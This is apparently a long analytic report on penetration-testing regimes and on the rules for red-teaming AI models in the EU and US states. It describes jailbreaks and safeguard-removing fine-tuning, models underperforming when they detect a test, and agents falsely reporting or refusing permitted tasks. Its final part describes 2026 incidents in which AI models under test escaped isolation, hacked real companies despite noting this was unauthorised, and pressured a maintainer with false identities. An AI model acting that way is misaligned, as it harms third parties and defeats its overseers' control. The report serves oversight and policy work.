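The latest annual summary of CBEST findings, published in January 2026 by the Bank of England (2025) and the other UK regulators, draws on 13 assessments. Testers carried out 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. A tactic is a step in an attack, such as stealing a password or moving to another machine. The Bank does not give the number of failed attempts, or of successes that followed a leg-up (help given to the testers), so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate.

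The Bank of England's report for 2023 and the Bank of England's for 2024 contain much the same weaknesses.

| Area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Poorly protected privileged and service accounts | Excessive rights, shared privileged accounts | Excessive rights for administrator and service accounts |
| Passwords and login | Credentials in internal repositories, no second login check on critical servers | Weak or plain-text passwords, no second login check for administrators | Weak or plain-text passwords, some in spreadsheets |
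| Configuration | Insecure templates and certificates | Inconsistent settings, missing updates | Inconsistent settings, missing updates |
| Networks | Poorly separated corporate networks | Flat networks, development not separated from live systems | Critical assets and live systems not separated |
| Detection and response | Missing logs, too few specialists | Poorly tuned detection, failure to contain testers | Poorly tuned detection, unnoticed data theft |
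| Staff | Technical details in job descriptions | Phishing, oversharing online | Phishing, help desks that did not check callers' identity |

None of the three reports gives the number of firms with each weakness, and only the latest gives the number of assessments. Some defences worked against the testers. In 2023 the Bank of England described passwords that resisted cracking, staff who quickly reported phishing emails, and security teams that removed the testers before they reached an important service. But some firms in its 2024 report detected the testers and could not contain them.

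### Why the same weaknesses return

The tests may improve firms even if the same weaknesses appear every year. A CBEST project takes so long that the firms tested each year are probably mostly different, and a weak password at one bank in 2025 does not show whether another bank fixed its passwords after a test in 2023.

Red teams usually take the easiest route, which also makes the lists of findings look alike. In a bank with tens of thousands of accounts, they may need only one weak password. If the bank fixed nine in ten of its weak passwords, the testers could still report "weak passwords", even if finding one took them three weeks instead of an afternoon. Better measures of progress would be how long each stage took, how much help the testers needed and when the defenders noticed them. CBEST assessments record some of this, but the regulators do not publish it as a yearly trend.

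There is also some reason to think the tests keep finding weaknesses that matter. In the 2025 report, the National Cyber Security Centre gives examples of real attackers who used the same weaknesses. The criminal group Scattered Spider persuaded help desks to reset passwords, and the WannaCry attack of 2017 spread through Windows machines that lacked an available update. This evidence is slightly circular, because CBEST scenarios imitate known attackers.

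The reports cannot settle the question because the regulators do not compare tested firms with similar untested ones, or a firm's first test with its second. They also choose firms for their importance to the financial system, so an untested firm is likely to be smaller and have a different security budget. One fair method would be to test eligible firms in random order, then compare firms on their second test with firms on their first in the same year. With about 13 assessments a year, this would take a long time.

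Firms' own scores are a poor substitute. In 2023 and 2024, firms rated their day-to-day threat intelligence work among their weakest areas. In 2025, most rated it their strongest, and average scores in all four areas were above target. The firms may have improved, or a different group of firms may have scored itself more generously.

### How many card businesses keep up with testing

The data on PCI DSS are better, although they come from a small and unrepresentative sample. Six assessment firms, including Verizon, supplied anonymised results from interim assessments for Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*. Interim assessments take place several months before the final yearly assessment, so they catch businesses that let their controls lapse between yearly assessments. Nearly all the businesses had passed an earlier assessment.

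In 2023, 47.6% of the businesses assessed met every part of PCI DSS Requirement 11, the group of rules on testing. This group had the lowest score of the 12 in every year from 2014 to 2023. Within it, 67.7% of businesses met the rules on penetration testing and 61.5% met the rules on vulnerability scans, which are much cheaper. In 15.4% of cases, assessors could not confirm that the business had corrected the exploitable flaws found in its penetration test and retested them.

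The longer-term trend is somewhat better. Verizon's head of payment-card services told Fortune (2015) that only 33% of companies had tested their systems adequately. The figure in Verizon's 2020 report was 51.9%, according to Security Magazine, and it has stayed near half since.

Verizon does not state how many businesses it studied, but the percentages fit samples of about 65 in 2023 and 35 in 2022. With samples that small, the fall in Requirement 11 compliance from 52.9% in 2022 to 47.6% in 2023 could easily be chance. Verizon also acknowledges that its sample is biased. All the assessments used version 3.2.1 of the standard, which the Council retired in March 2024, so they don't measure how well businesses are meeting the current Requirement 11.4. In July 2026, Verizon's *PCI DSS requirements for banks* still cited the 2024 figures.

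Only 14.3% of the businesses met the whole of PCI DSS at the interim assessment in 2023, down from 55.4% in 2016. But on average the businesses were missing just 4.5% of the required controls, and a single missed scan is enough to make a business non-compliant. Verizon attributes part of the fall to the work of preparing for version 4.0.

### Breaches at businesses that had passed

The finance chief of the US retailer Target told the Senate that the company was certified as PCI DSS compliant as recently as September 2013, according to Digital Transactions. Criminals broke in that November and December. *The Target Data Breach* (Weiss and Miller, 2014) puts the loss at about 40 million card numbers and the personal information of up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) gives a total of up to 110 million people,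 which matches the sum of those two figures.

Days after the breach became public, Target hired Verizon to test its networks because it expected banks to sue. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained the confidential report. Once inside the network, the testers found nothing to stop them from reaching every cash register in every Target store.

Target had passed an assessment and, about three months later, failed an internal test in a very basic way. The network may have changed in between, or the assessor may have relied on records and samples that missed the problem. Target's finance chief gave no details of the assessment, so it is hard to know which. Other breached retailers and payment processors had also passed their latest yearly inspections.

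When a business that had complied with PCI DSS is breached, the industry's usual reply is that it had stopped complying by the time of the attack. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) states that Verizon investigated nearly 300 card breaches between 2010 and 2016 and that none of the businesses was fully compliant when the breach happened. In 2015 and 2016, about half of the businesses in Verizon's interim assessments were fully compliant. If compliance made no difference, some of the breached businesses should have been compliant too, so the absence of any looks like strong evidence that compliance matters.

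But an investigator arrives after the break-in and knows the attacker's route, which often proves that a control had failed. If the attacker came in through a server without the latest updates, the business had probably broken the rule on updates. An assessor who visited a month earlier might have sampled other servers and passed the business. The figure of zero therefore shows that breached businesses had broken a rule, but not that an assessor would have noticed beforehand.

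Assessment reports can also be wrong. In 2014 someone broke into the computers of the Starwood hotel chain, and the attack went unnoticed until September 2018, after Marriott had bought the chain. It affected an estimated 339 million guest records, and the UK's Information Commissioner fined Marriott £18.4 million, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Marriott is fined £18.4m for massive data breach*.

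An outside firm that Marriott hired to carry out PCI DSS audits wrongly reported that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, was in place (Bird & Bird, *Information Commissioner fines Marriott International Inc. £18.4 million*). The Information Commissioner accepted that Marriott had been right to rely on this information about its cardholder data environment (Orrick, 2020). A penetration tester with a valid password could have checked the claim by trying to log in.

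### Whether two testers would find the same flaws

Clients usually pay for only one test of a system, so they rarely learn what another tester would have found. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals each test the same university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each tester received $2,000, a student-level account and four days of access, and worked for about ten hours.

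The testers each submitted between three and 13 valid findings. The 69 findings covered 49 different flaws. The two testers with the most findings each found 27% of those flaws, and the average tester found 14%.

Eight of the ten testers found they could take over Windows machines through a remote-control device that had no password. Six found a flaw in a controller that administrators use to manage a server remotely. Most of the other flaws were found by only one or two testers.

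The two highest-scoring professionals had 13 and 8 findings. Judging by the titles in the full list, they had only one in common, a default password on the server controllers. The top scorer's list does not include the remote-control device, so a client who hired only that person would have missed one of the easiest ways in.

The testers also disagreed with the researchers about severity, and their ratings differed from the final ones in at least 24 of the 69 valid findings. In one case, a directory exposed the details of 27,000 users, which the tester rated informational and the researchers rated critical.

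All ten began much as SP 800-115 and PTES suggest, by scanning the network for machines and services, and many used the same tools. They differed in what they chose to pursue next. One noted a suspicious directory server to investigate later but never went back to it. A standard that only sets out the phases of a test is unlikely to remove such differences.

The spread would probably be narrower in an ordinary test of a single website. Nobody can examine 8,000 machines properly in ten hours, and Lin and colleagues note that most penetration tests last one to two weeks. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and allowed some activity they would normally have blocked. The percentages come from only ten people on one network, so they are a rough guide at best.

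### AI agents on the same network

Lin and colleagues also tested AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of an attack by itself. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that assigns tasks to several other models at once, and a separate module that checks findings before submission. The better of its two versions came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and the other version beat five of them.

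The ranking depends partly on the scoring, which gave extra credit for technically difficult flaws. Nine of the 11 submissions from the better version of ARTEMIS were valid, and by that count alone it would have come third. Five of the other version's 11 submissions were invalid or duplicates, compared with only two of the professionals' 71. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page.

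Other agents did worse. Codex and CyAgent mostly submitted the kind of flaw a scanner would find. Claude Code and another agent refused the task, and a third agent stalled while exploring the network, so all three found nothing.

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour in model charges, compared with $60 for a professional. The $59 doesn't cover the time of the researcher who watched every run and could stop it. The researchers stress that ARTEMIS can cost $18 an hour, but that figure is for a cheaper version.

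The study tested models from 2025. In May 2026, UK regulators stated that current models had better cyber skills than a skilled practitioner, so the agents would probably do better if the study were repeated.

### What it means when a test finds nothing

A penetration test that finds nothing shows that the testers did not find a way in with the methods, time and scope they had. This result is more reassuring if the testers are good at finding flaws that exist.

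Suppose 80 of 100 companies have a serious flaw, and a test finds such a flaw half the time. Tests of all 100 companies will find the flaw at 40 and miss it at 40. With the 20 companies that have no serious flaw, that makes 60 tests that find nothing. A company whose test finds nothing therefore still has a 40 in 60, or 67%, chance of having a serious flaw. If the test finds nine flaws in ten, only 28 tests will find nothing, and eight of those 28 companies, or 29%, will have a serious flaw.

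A second test helps if the new team works independently. In the first case, it would find half of the 40 missed flaws. That would leave 20 companies with a flaw and 20 without, so a company with two empty reports would have a 50% chance of having a flaw.

But testers often share the same blind spots. The university network had an old server controller whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to open its login page. All ten professionals missed the flaw because they gave up when their browsers failed. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in by using a command-line tool that can ignore the problem. Ten tests that found nothing on that machine would have looked like strong evidence that it was secure, even though all ten testers had relied on a browser.

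Knowing why a tester missed a flaw is also useful. Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four flaws that people had found and it had not. It then found each flaw at least once, so it could exploit them but had not recognised where to look. A client can learn something similar by leaving a harmless known weakness on a system and seeing whether the testers report it. The client should at least ask for a list of the machines and techniques the testers tried. If they found nothing, the list can support a narrow claim, for example that an outsider could not get past the login page with any of the listed methods in five days.

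### Whether compliance makes testing a formality

Critics of compulsory testing say that businesses end up testing to satisfy the assessor. Some of the best support for this comes from Verizon, which sells assessments. In an older Network Computing article, *Most Organizations Fall Short On PCI DSS, Verizon Reports*, a Verizon specialist compares compliance to a roller coaster that climbs when the assessor arrives and slides for the rest of the year. In its 2024 report, Verizon says many businesses take a "fire and forget" approach, setting up a control without checking whether it keeps working.

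Verizon blames the way businesses manage the controls more than the controls themselves, and recommends measuring how well the controls work throughout the year. Verizon also sells advice on managing controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the interim results support it, because nearly all of these businesses had passed before. Most therefore knew how to meet the rules and had since stopped meeting at least one of them. The results do not show that the businesses would test more carefully without a rule, and some might not test at all.

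In the Marriott case, the Information Commissioner wrote that following industry guidance on some types of data "does not obviate or reduce" a company's responsibility for the rest, as quoted in Clifford Chance's *Information Commissioner imposes second significantly reduced GDPR penalty* (2020). A business that tests only what PCI DSS covers can therefore still be fined for neglecting its other systems.

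In the 2025 CBEST report, the Bank of England warns firms against quick fixes that don't address the underlying cause. It suggests planning repairs by how much each one reduces risk, then checking that they work. The report sets no new expectations, but the Bank strongly encourages firms to use a different testing company for each CBEST, and regulators will ask those that don't to explain why.

The university study supports that advice, because a new team is likely to find flaws that the last one missed. But changing testers also makes progress harder to measure. If the new team gives a bank an entirely different list of weaknesses, the bank cannot tell whether its security has changed or the testers just looked for different things. Asking the new team to repeat the old team's successful attacks before trying its own would help the bank tell the difference.

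## How adversarial testing of AI systems is specified in 2026

Security testers and AI developers use "red teaming" to mean different things. A security red team attacks an organisation covertly to find out whether its defenders, the blue team, notice. In AI, the term has come to mean trying to make a model misbehave, for example by asking it for malicious software and claiming that it is for a training course. This usually involves neither secrecy nor a blue team.

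Results are also harder to reproduce with a language model. In the earlier website example, the crafted file gives the tester control of the server, and it would probably work again the next day. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may succeed only 5% of the time. A tester who makes that request ten times has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of never seeing it succeed. The number of attempts therefore matters much more than in most penetration tests.

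The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses "red-teaming" in both senses. One passage lists it as a way to evaluate a model, alongside benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. A tester doing this would ask the model to write an exploit, for example. Another passage calls for frequent red-teaming to check who can get into the developer's network and buildings. For this, a tester might try to steal the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A contract for "red teaming" needs to state which kind the developer is buying.

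The Code avoids a similar confusion by using the term "risk modelling". According to its glossary, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, this term was chosen over "threat modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

### The testing duty in EU law

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). These are highly capable models whose effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society could spread widely across the EU market. As part of the evaluation, providers must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks.

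The clause does not set a minimum test length or any qualifications for testers. It also assumes that standardised protocols exist. Under *Recital 114*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, evaluation should take place particularly before the model first goes on the market. The testing can be internal or independent "as appropriate", so a developer could use only its own staff.

The duty began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, after a grace period for providers to work with its AI Office (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission can now request information, demand access to a model or order a recall.

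The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Companies that sign it get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 55 and prove its compliance another way. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as the Code itself states.

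### An evaluation under the Code

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is very good at programming. Under the Code, the developer must always examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks
- manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

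The developer also has to look for other systemic risks. It has less freedom over scope here than a bank that commissions its own penetration test, and could not leave out cyber-attacks just because it expected an embarrassing result.

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, such as a criminal with little technical skill using the model to break into a bank's software supplier. The evaluators then try to bring out everything the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation. They must at least match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, so if the criminal could connect it to hacking tools and let it try for days, the evaluators should do the same. They must also reproduce how the developer expects customers to use the model, and minimise the risk that it deliberately underperforms because it has detected the test.

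The evaluators also test the safeguards by attacking them. They can use jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around the model's refusals, or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can remove the model's safeguards.

Suppose the evaluators set 50 hacking tasks. Without safeguards, the model completes 20 of them. The version for customers completes one, but with jailbreaks it completes 12. The score of 20 measures what the model can do, and the score of 12 is closer to what a determined criminal could get from the released product. A developer that published only the score of one would make the model look much safer than it is. The Code requires developers to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the fully elicited model, and to test safeguards under attack if their decision to release relies on them.

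All this work must be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. The glossary suggests ways to show this, such as running the test many times and keeping test questions out of the training data, but the Code sets no minimum number of tasks or attempts.

The developer finally compares the estimated risk with limits it has set itself, allowing a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again before going ahead. These limits are closer to a pass mark than anything in CBEST or TIBER-EU, but the developer also decides whether the model has met them, although it has to justify that decision to the AI Office.

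### Time, access and qualifications

The Code suggests at least 20 business days (four weeks) for most evaluations, including designing the test, fixing errors in it, running it and analysing the results. DORA requires 12 weeks for the attack alone. The Code's figure is only an example, so a developer could argue that a familiar test needs less time.

The Code provides for broader access. Evaluators should get what they need for the test, which may include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning, information about its training data and past results. They should also be able to use the version with the fewest safeguards. Penetration testers call this white-box testing. Developers must provide enough computing power for long or repeated runs, and engineers to find software faults that could make the model look less capable than it is.

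The evaluation team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code gives three indications of this:

- a relevant PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience
- having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

None of these examines whether someone can attack a model. A biologist with a PhD might know which answers would help a terrorist, but not how to get past the model's safeguards to obtain them. The Code deals with this by judging the team as a whole, whereas CBEST relies on CREST examinations for particular roles.

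### When the developer needs outsiders

The Code goes further than the Act by requiring independent external evaluators as well as internal ones. It has two exceptions.

The first exception covers a model that is similar to, or safer than, one already accepted as safe. The developer must not foresee a materially different way for the risk to arise or know of any difference likely to increase the risk materially, and the new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks. A developer could probably use this exception for a smaller, cheaper version of an old model, but it would be harder to justify for a new flagship model. The older model may never have had an external test, because any model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the comparison if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

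The second exception applies when the developer looks early and cannot find qualified evaluators. A public call open for 20 business days is the Code's example of a sufficient search. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. DORA has a similar exception for underqualified testers, but under the Code the model may get no external test. The Code also does not define a reasonable offer, and a developer might get no applications because it offered a low fee or very little time.

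External evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, according to the glossary on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This excludes a subsidiary, but it is less clear whether it excludes a small firm that earns most of its income from testing one developer's models.

After release, a developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the similar-model exception applies. The developer promises not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by more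 than 30 business days only in exceptional cases.

This promise partly serves the purpose of a permission letter in a penetration test, but it does not bind a cloud company whose servers an experiment might reach.

### What the AI Office receives

Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report. The Code requires the report to describe the tests, how the evaluators elicited and scored the model's behaviour, and all results that matter for understanding the risks. The report also covers the access and resources that evaluators received, which helps a reader interpret a test that found nothing. The developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what would invalidate that judgement, and how external evaluators influenced the decision. The report includes the external evaluators' own reports where available, subject to confidentiality.

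The report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These let an official check how a test worked, but they are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. If a model did something dangerous in 1% of runs, five random samples would have about a 5% chance of including an example. A 95% chance would take 299 samples. The developer must also include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but an official has to suspect a problem first.

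### Audits under US state law

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to commission an independent audit every year. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York also regulate these developers but do not require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

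The auditor examines whether the developer has obeyed the Act and whether its internal controls are adequate for compliance. According to the summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Act requires each developer to write and publish a framework covering subjects such as catastrophic risks, safeguards, cybersecurity and third-party evaluations. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor must determine whether the developer has "substantially complied".

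This is an audit, like the check of the patching policy in the website example. If the framework commits the developer to testing for cyber risks, the auditor can check that the test took place and that managers saw the results. She can probably do that without attacking the model herself. The developer also writes its own framework, and a modest commitment is easier to meet than an ambitious one.

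According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the Illinois auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The auditor must have technical expertise and auditing competence, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Those standards were not written for attacks on language models, so they will probably give more guidance on evidence and independence than on testing for jailbreaks.

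California has passed two laws about the people who do this work. One of them, AB 1405, became law on 9 September 2026 and requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. The law covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

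Registration is not an examination. Auditors describe their services, list any certificates and the standards they use, and explain any claims they make about the accuracy of their methods. The state publishes a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The rules on independence are more demanding. Auditors may not:

- evaluate their own work, such as a control they designed for the client
- seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit
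- assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the past 12 months

Reasonable payment from the client is not in itself a conflict of interest. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence and competence instead.

AB 1405 handles the limits of an audit unusually well, requiring the report to list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. DORA's attestation can leave out the help that testers received. The AB 1405 text published by CalMatters also requires auditors to keep the report and supporting evidence for at least ten years, whereas under PTES testers destroy their data once the client accepts the report. A firm that did both audits and penetration tests for an AI developer would need to decide which rule applied to a record of a successful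 jailbreak.

The other Californian law, SB 813, comes closer to accreditation. By 1 January 2028, the state must publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must submit their proposed benchmarks and methods, and the state must develop procedures to suspend or remove organisations for reasons such as conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. The organisations can charge market rates, but their fees cannot depend on the result.

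No developer has to hire one of these organisations. The main incentive to do so may be that an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system.

### Guides and draft standards

Article 55 requires standardised protocols, and California's auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Many of these protocols and standards are still general or in draft.

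In 2025, NIST outlined a possible standard for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. It proposed a high-level framework to help organisations design their own tests, and did not expect to recommend specific methods because they were changing quickly. NIST planned to write only a first draft and pass it on, after which it expected no more influence than a typical contributor to a national body of ISO/IEC, the international standards organisations.

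The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI. The Forum, an industry body for developers of such models, argued that these models need practices that are less relevant to narrower systems. The request is reasonable because testing a loan-scoring program has little in common with searching for dangerous capabilities. The Forum would also be well placed to influence such an appendix through its own reports.

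One of those reports, by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm a developer's claims, add independence and bring in missing expertise. They support two stages of internal work, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. The Forum recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves each member to decide when that is. The EU's Code, by contrast, makes external testing the default.

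Government institutes have made more progress on automated tests. In February 2026, NIST (2026) reported that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had released draft best practices for automated benchmark evaluations and asked for comments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) followed in July with its own guidance for third-party evaluators. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

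In an automated evaluation, a program gives a language model questions or tasks and scores each answer without direct human judgement. Another language model often does the scoring, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Agreement on how to run these evaluations should make results from different evaluators easier to compare. Clients of penetration testers have wanted comparable results for years.

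But an automated evaluation is closer to a vulnerability scan than to an inventive attacker's work. It can repeat 1,000 known jailbreaks with little effort, but may miss one that a person would think of after reading the model's first refusal. The network has also discussed testing AI agents, but UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that members still had open questions about how to evaluate them.

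Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few resources for evaluating AI cover the whole process in a usable form or present evidence that they work in practice. The framework they propose is still a prototype in early testing.

### Where the rules run out

The table sets these texts against the matters a testing standard can settle.

| Matter | What the texts settle | What they leave open |
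|---|---|---|
| Who must test | The EU requires tests of models with systemic risk; Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028 | Whether an Illinois auditor has to test a model herself |
| Scope | The Code names four compulsory risks | Which scenarios to test, and how many |
| Permission | The Code protects independent evaluators from retaliation by the developer | Consent from other companies, and who can halt a test |
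| Method | The Code requires rigorous, state-of-the-art tests, including open-ended ones | The techniques and the number of attempts |
| Competence | The Code indicates suitable experience; Illinois requires technical expertise | A common examination for evaluators |
| Report | The Code requires methods, results and samples; AB 1405 requires a list of limitations | A shared scale for severity |
| Follow-up | The Code requires a new assessment if the risk is unacceptable | How to confirm that a specific jailbreak no longer works |

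The lack of a severity scale will make models hard to compare. The Code accepts a risk estimate in words, such as "moderate", or in numbers, such as a range of probabilities and costs. Two developers could therefore rate the same test results differently, one as "moderate" and the other as "critical". PTES gives testers much the same freedom, but a PTES report is usually for one client, whereas the AI Office has to compare reports from several competing companies.

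The Code is also less exact about the people who might misuse a model than about those who might steal it. For security, its glossary describes a non-state attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access to the developer. That description is specific enough for a tester to plan an attack on the developer's network. For misuse, evaluators have to match the abilities of whoever is relevant to the scenario. One team might assume a teenager with a free account and another a criminal gang with its own programmers, and their results would differ even if both tested the same model competently.

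The rules on halting a test are even less detailed. The Code's appendix on evaluations requires suitable security when evaluators get deeper access to a model, and another appendix calls for sandboxes, which isolate a model so that it cannot copy itself elsewhere. But unlike CBEST and DORA, the evaluation appendix does not specify who can stop a test. It also has no list of systems the model must not access and no instructions for evaluators who find that the model has reached one.

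## Which penetration-testing rules carry over to AI systems

Most AI products consist of a model inside layers of ordinary software, and an attacker will target the weakest layer. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats AI red teaming as a branch of security red teaming that should adopt its working rules. It draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about security red teams. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which testers and client agree on scope and permission. The review also found no descriptions of attacks on AI components in the security papers.

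*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise argues that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the application around it and the people it affects. According to Sinha and colleagues, opponents of a merger want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate rewards for finding them, and fear that security rules would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care which kind of flaw they use. That is a good answer for a bank's chatbot, which runs on servers someone can break into, but a weaker one for a bare model that might help a stranger make a weapon, because there is no network to enter and no bank to name its important services.

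### When the attacker is the system under test

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed or confirmed that models being tested for hacking skill had acted against real systems outside the test.

OpenAI's models were supposed to have no internet access during tests, but they got out through an internal software service and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May. When the service failed in early July, the staff who repaired it did not know how serious those signs were, and the tests resumed. OpenAI did not run its software for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests, but estimates that the current version would have alerted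 staff more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes, from OpenAI's technical report, that the company missed several warnings.

Irregular, a firm that provides test environments, was involved in the incidents at the other three companies. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six of these runs, in which Claude models reached the internet and broke into three organisations in total, although their instructions said they had no internet access. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's incident to a configuration error too, and Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's models also reached the internet during a test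 at Irregular.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. One of Anthropic's tests had a similar name clash.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

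| Test | What was missing or failed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | Isolation failed; nobody ran the reasoning monitors; early warnings did not halt the tests |
| Anthropic's at Irregular | Internet access open by mistake; no stated limits on where to search; no live monitoring |
| Meta's at Irregular | Internet access open by mistake |
| Google's at Irregular | Internet access open by mistake; a fictional target with a real company's name |
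| AISI's own | Internet access open without fine controls; no stated ban on using it against others; no monitoring built for the test |

Ordinary rules of engagement would have covered much of this. PTES, for example, tells testers to confirm who owns every target. Here, that would have meant checking whether the invented company really existed.

But a human tester can sign the rules, phone a contact when she is unsure, and lose her job or go to jail if she breaks them. Reasons like these stop her at the login page in the earlier example of the supplier's console. An evaluator cannot rely on a model to stop there. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had explained which systems were in scope. But some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and carried on.

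Evaluators should therefore state the scope and enforce it with network controls. AISI has concluded that containment should not depend on a model keeping to its limits. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest tests, and by 1 October 2026 it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. It then resumed most of its work.

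Sinha and colleagues compare software that acts against its developer's intentions to a dishonest employee. In 2025, such systems still seemed to them to pose very little risk. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to operational failures than to training failures, whereas OpenAI calls its models' behaviour misaligned. An evaluator needs the same network controls whichever explanation is correct.

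The halt rule also carries over, but it has to work faster. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. CBEST sets no comparable time limit, so banks could borrow this one.

The model also needs an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. AISI found that errors in some of the instructions it gave agents made the task look impossible by the intended route. Other agents with correct instructions still broke the limits, so making a task solvable is only a partial safeguard.

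### Permission and safe harbours

A penetration tester's permission letter protects her because it comes from someone with the authority to give permission. Outside researchers who test an AI model often have no such letter. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers make two voluntary promises, one legal and one technical. They would not take legal action against good-faith research in the public interest that follows established practice for reporting security flaws, and they would not close the researchers' accounts for doing it.

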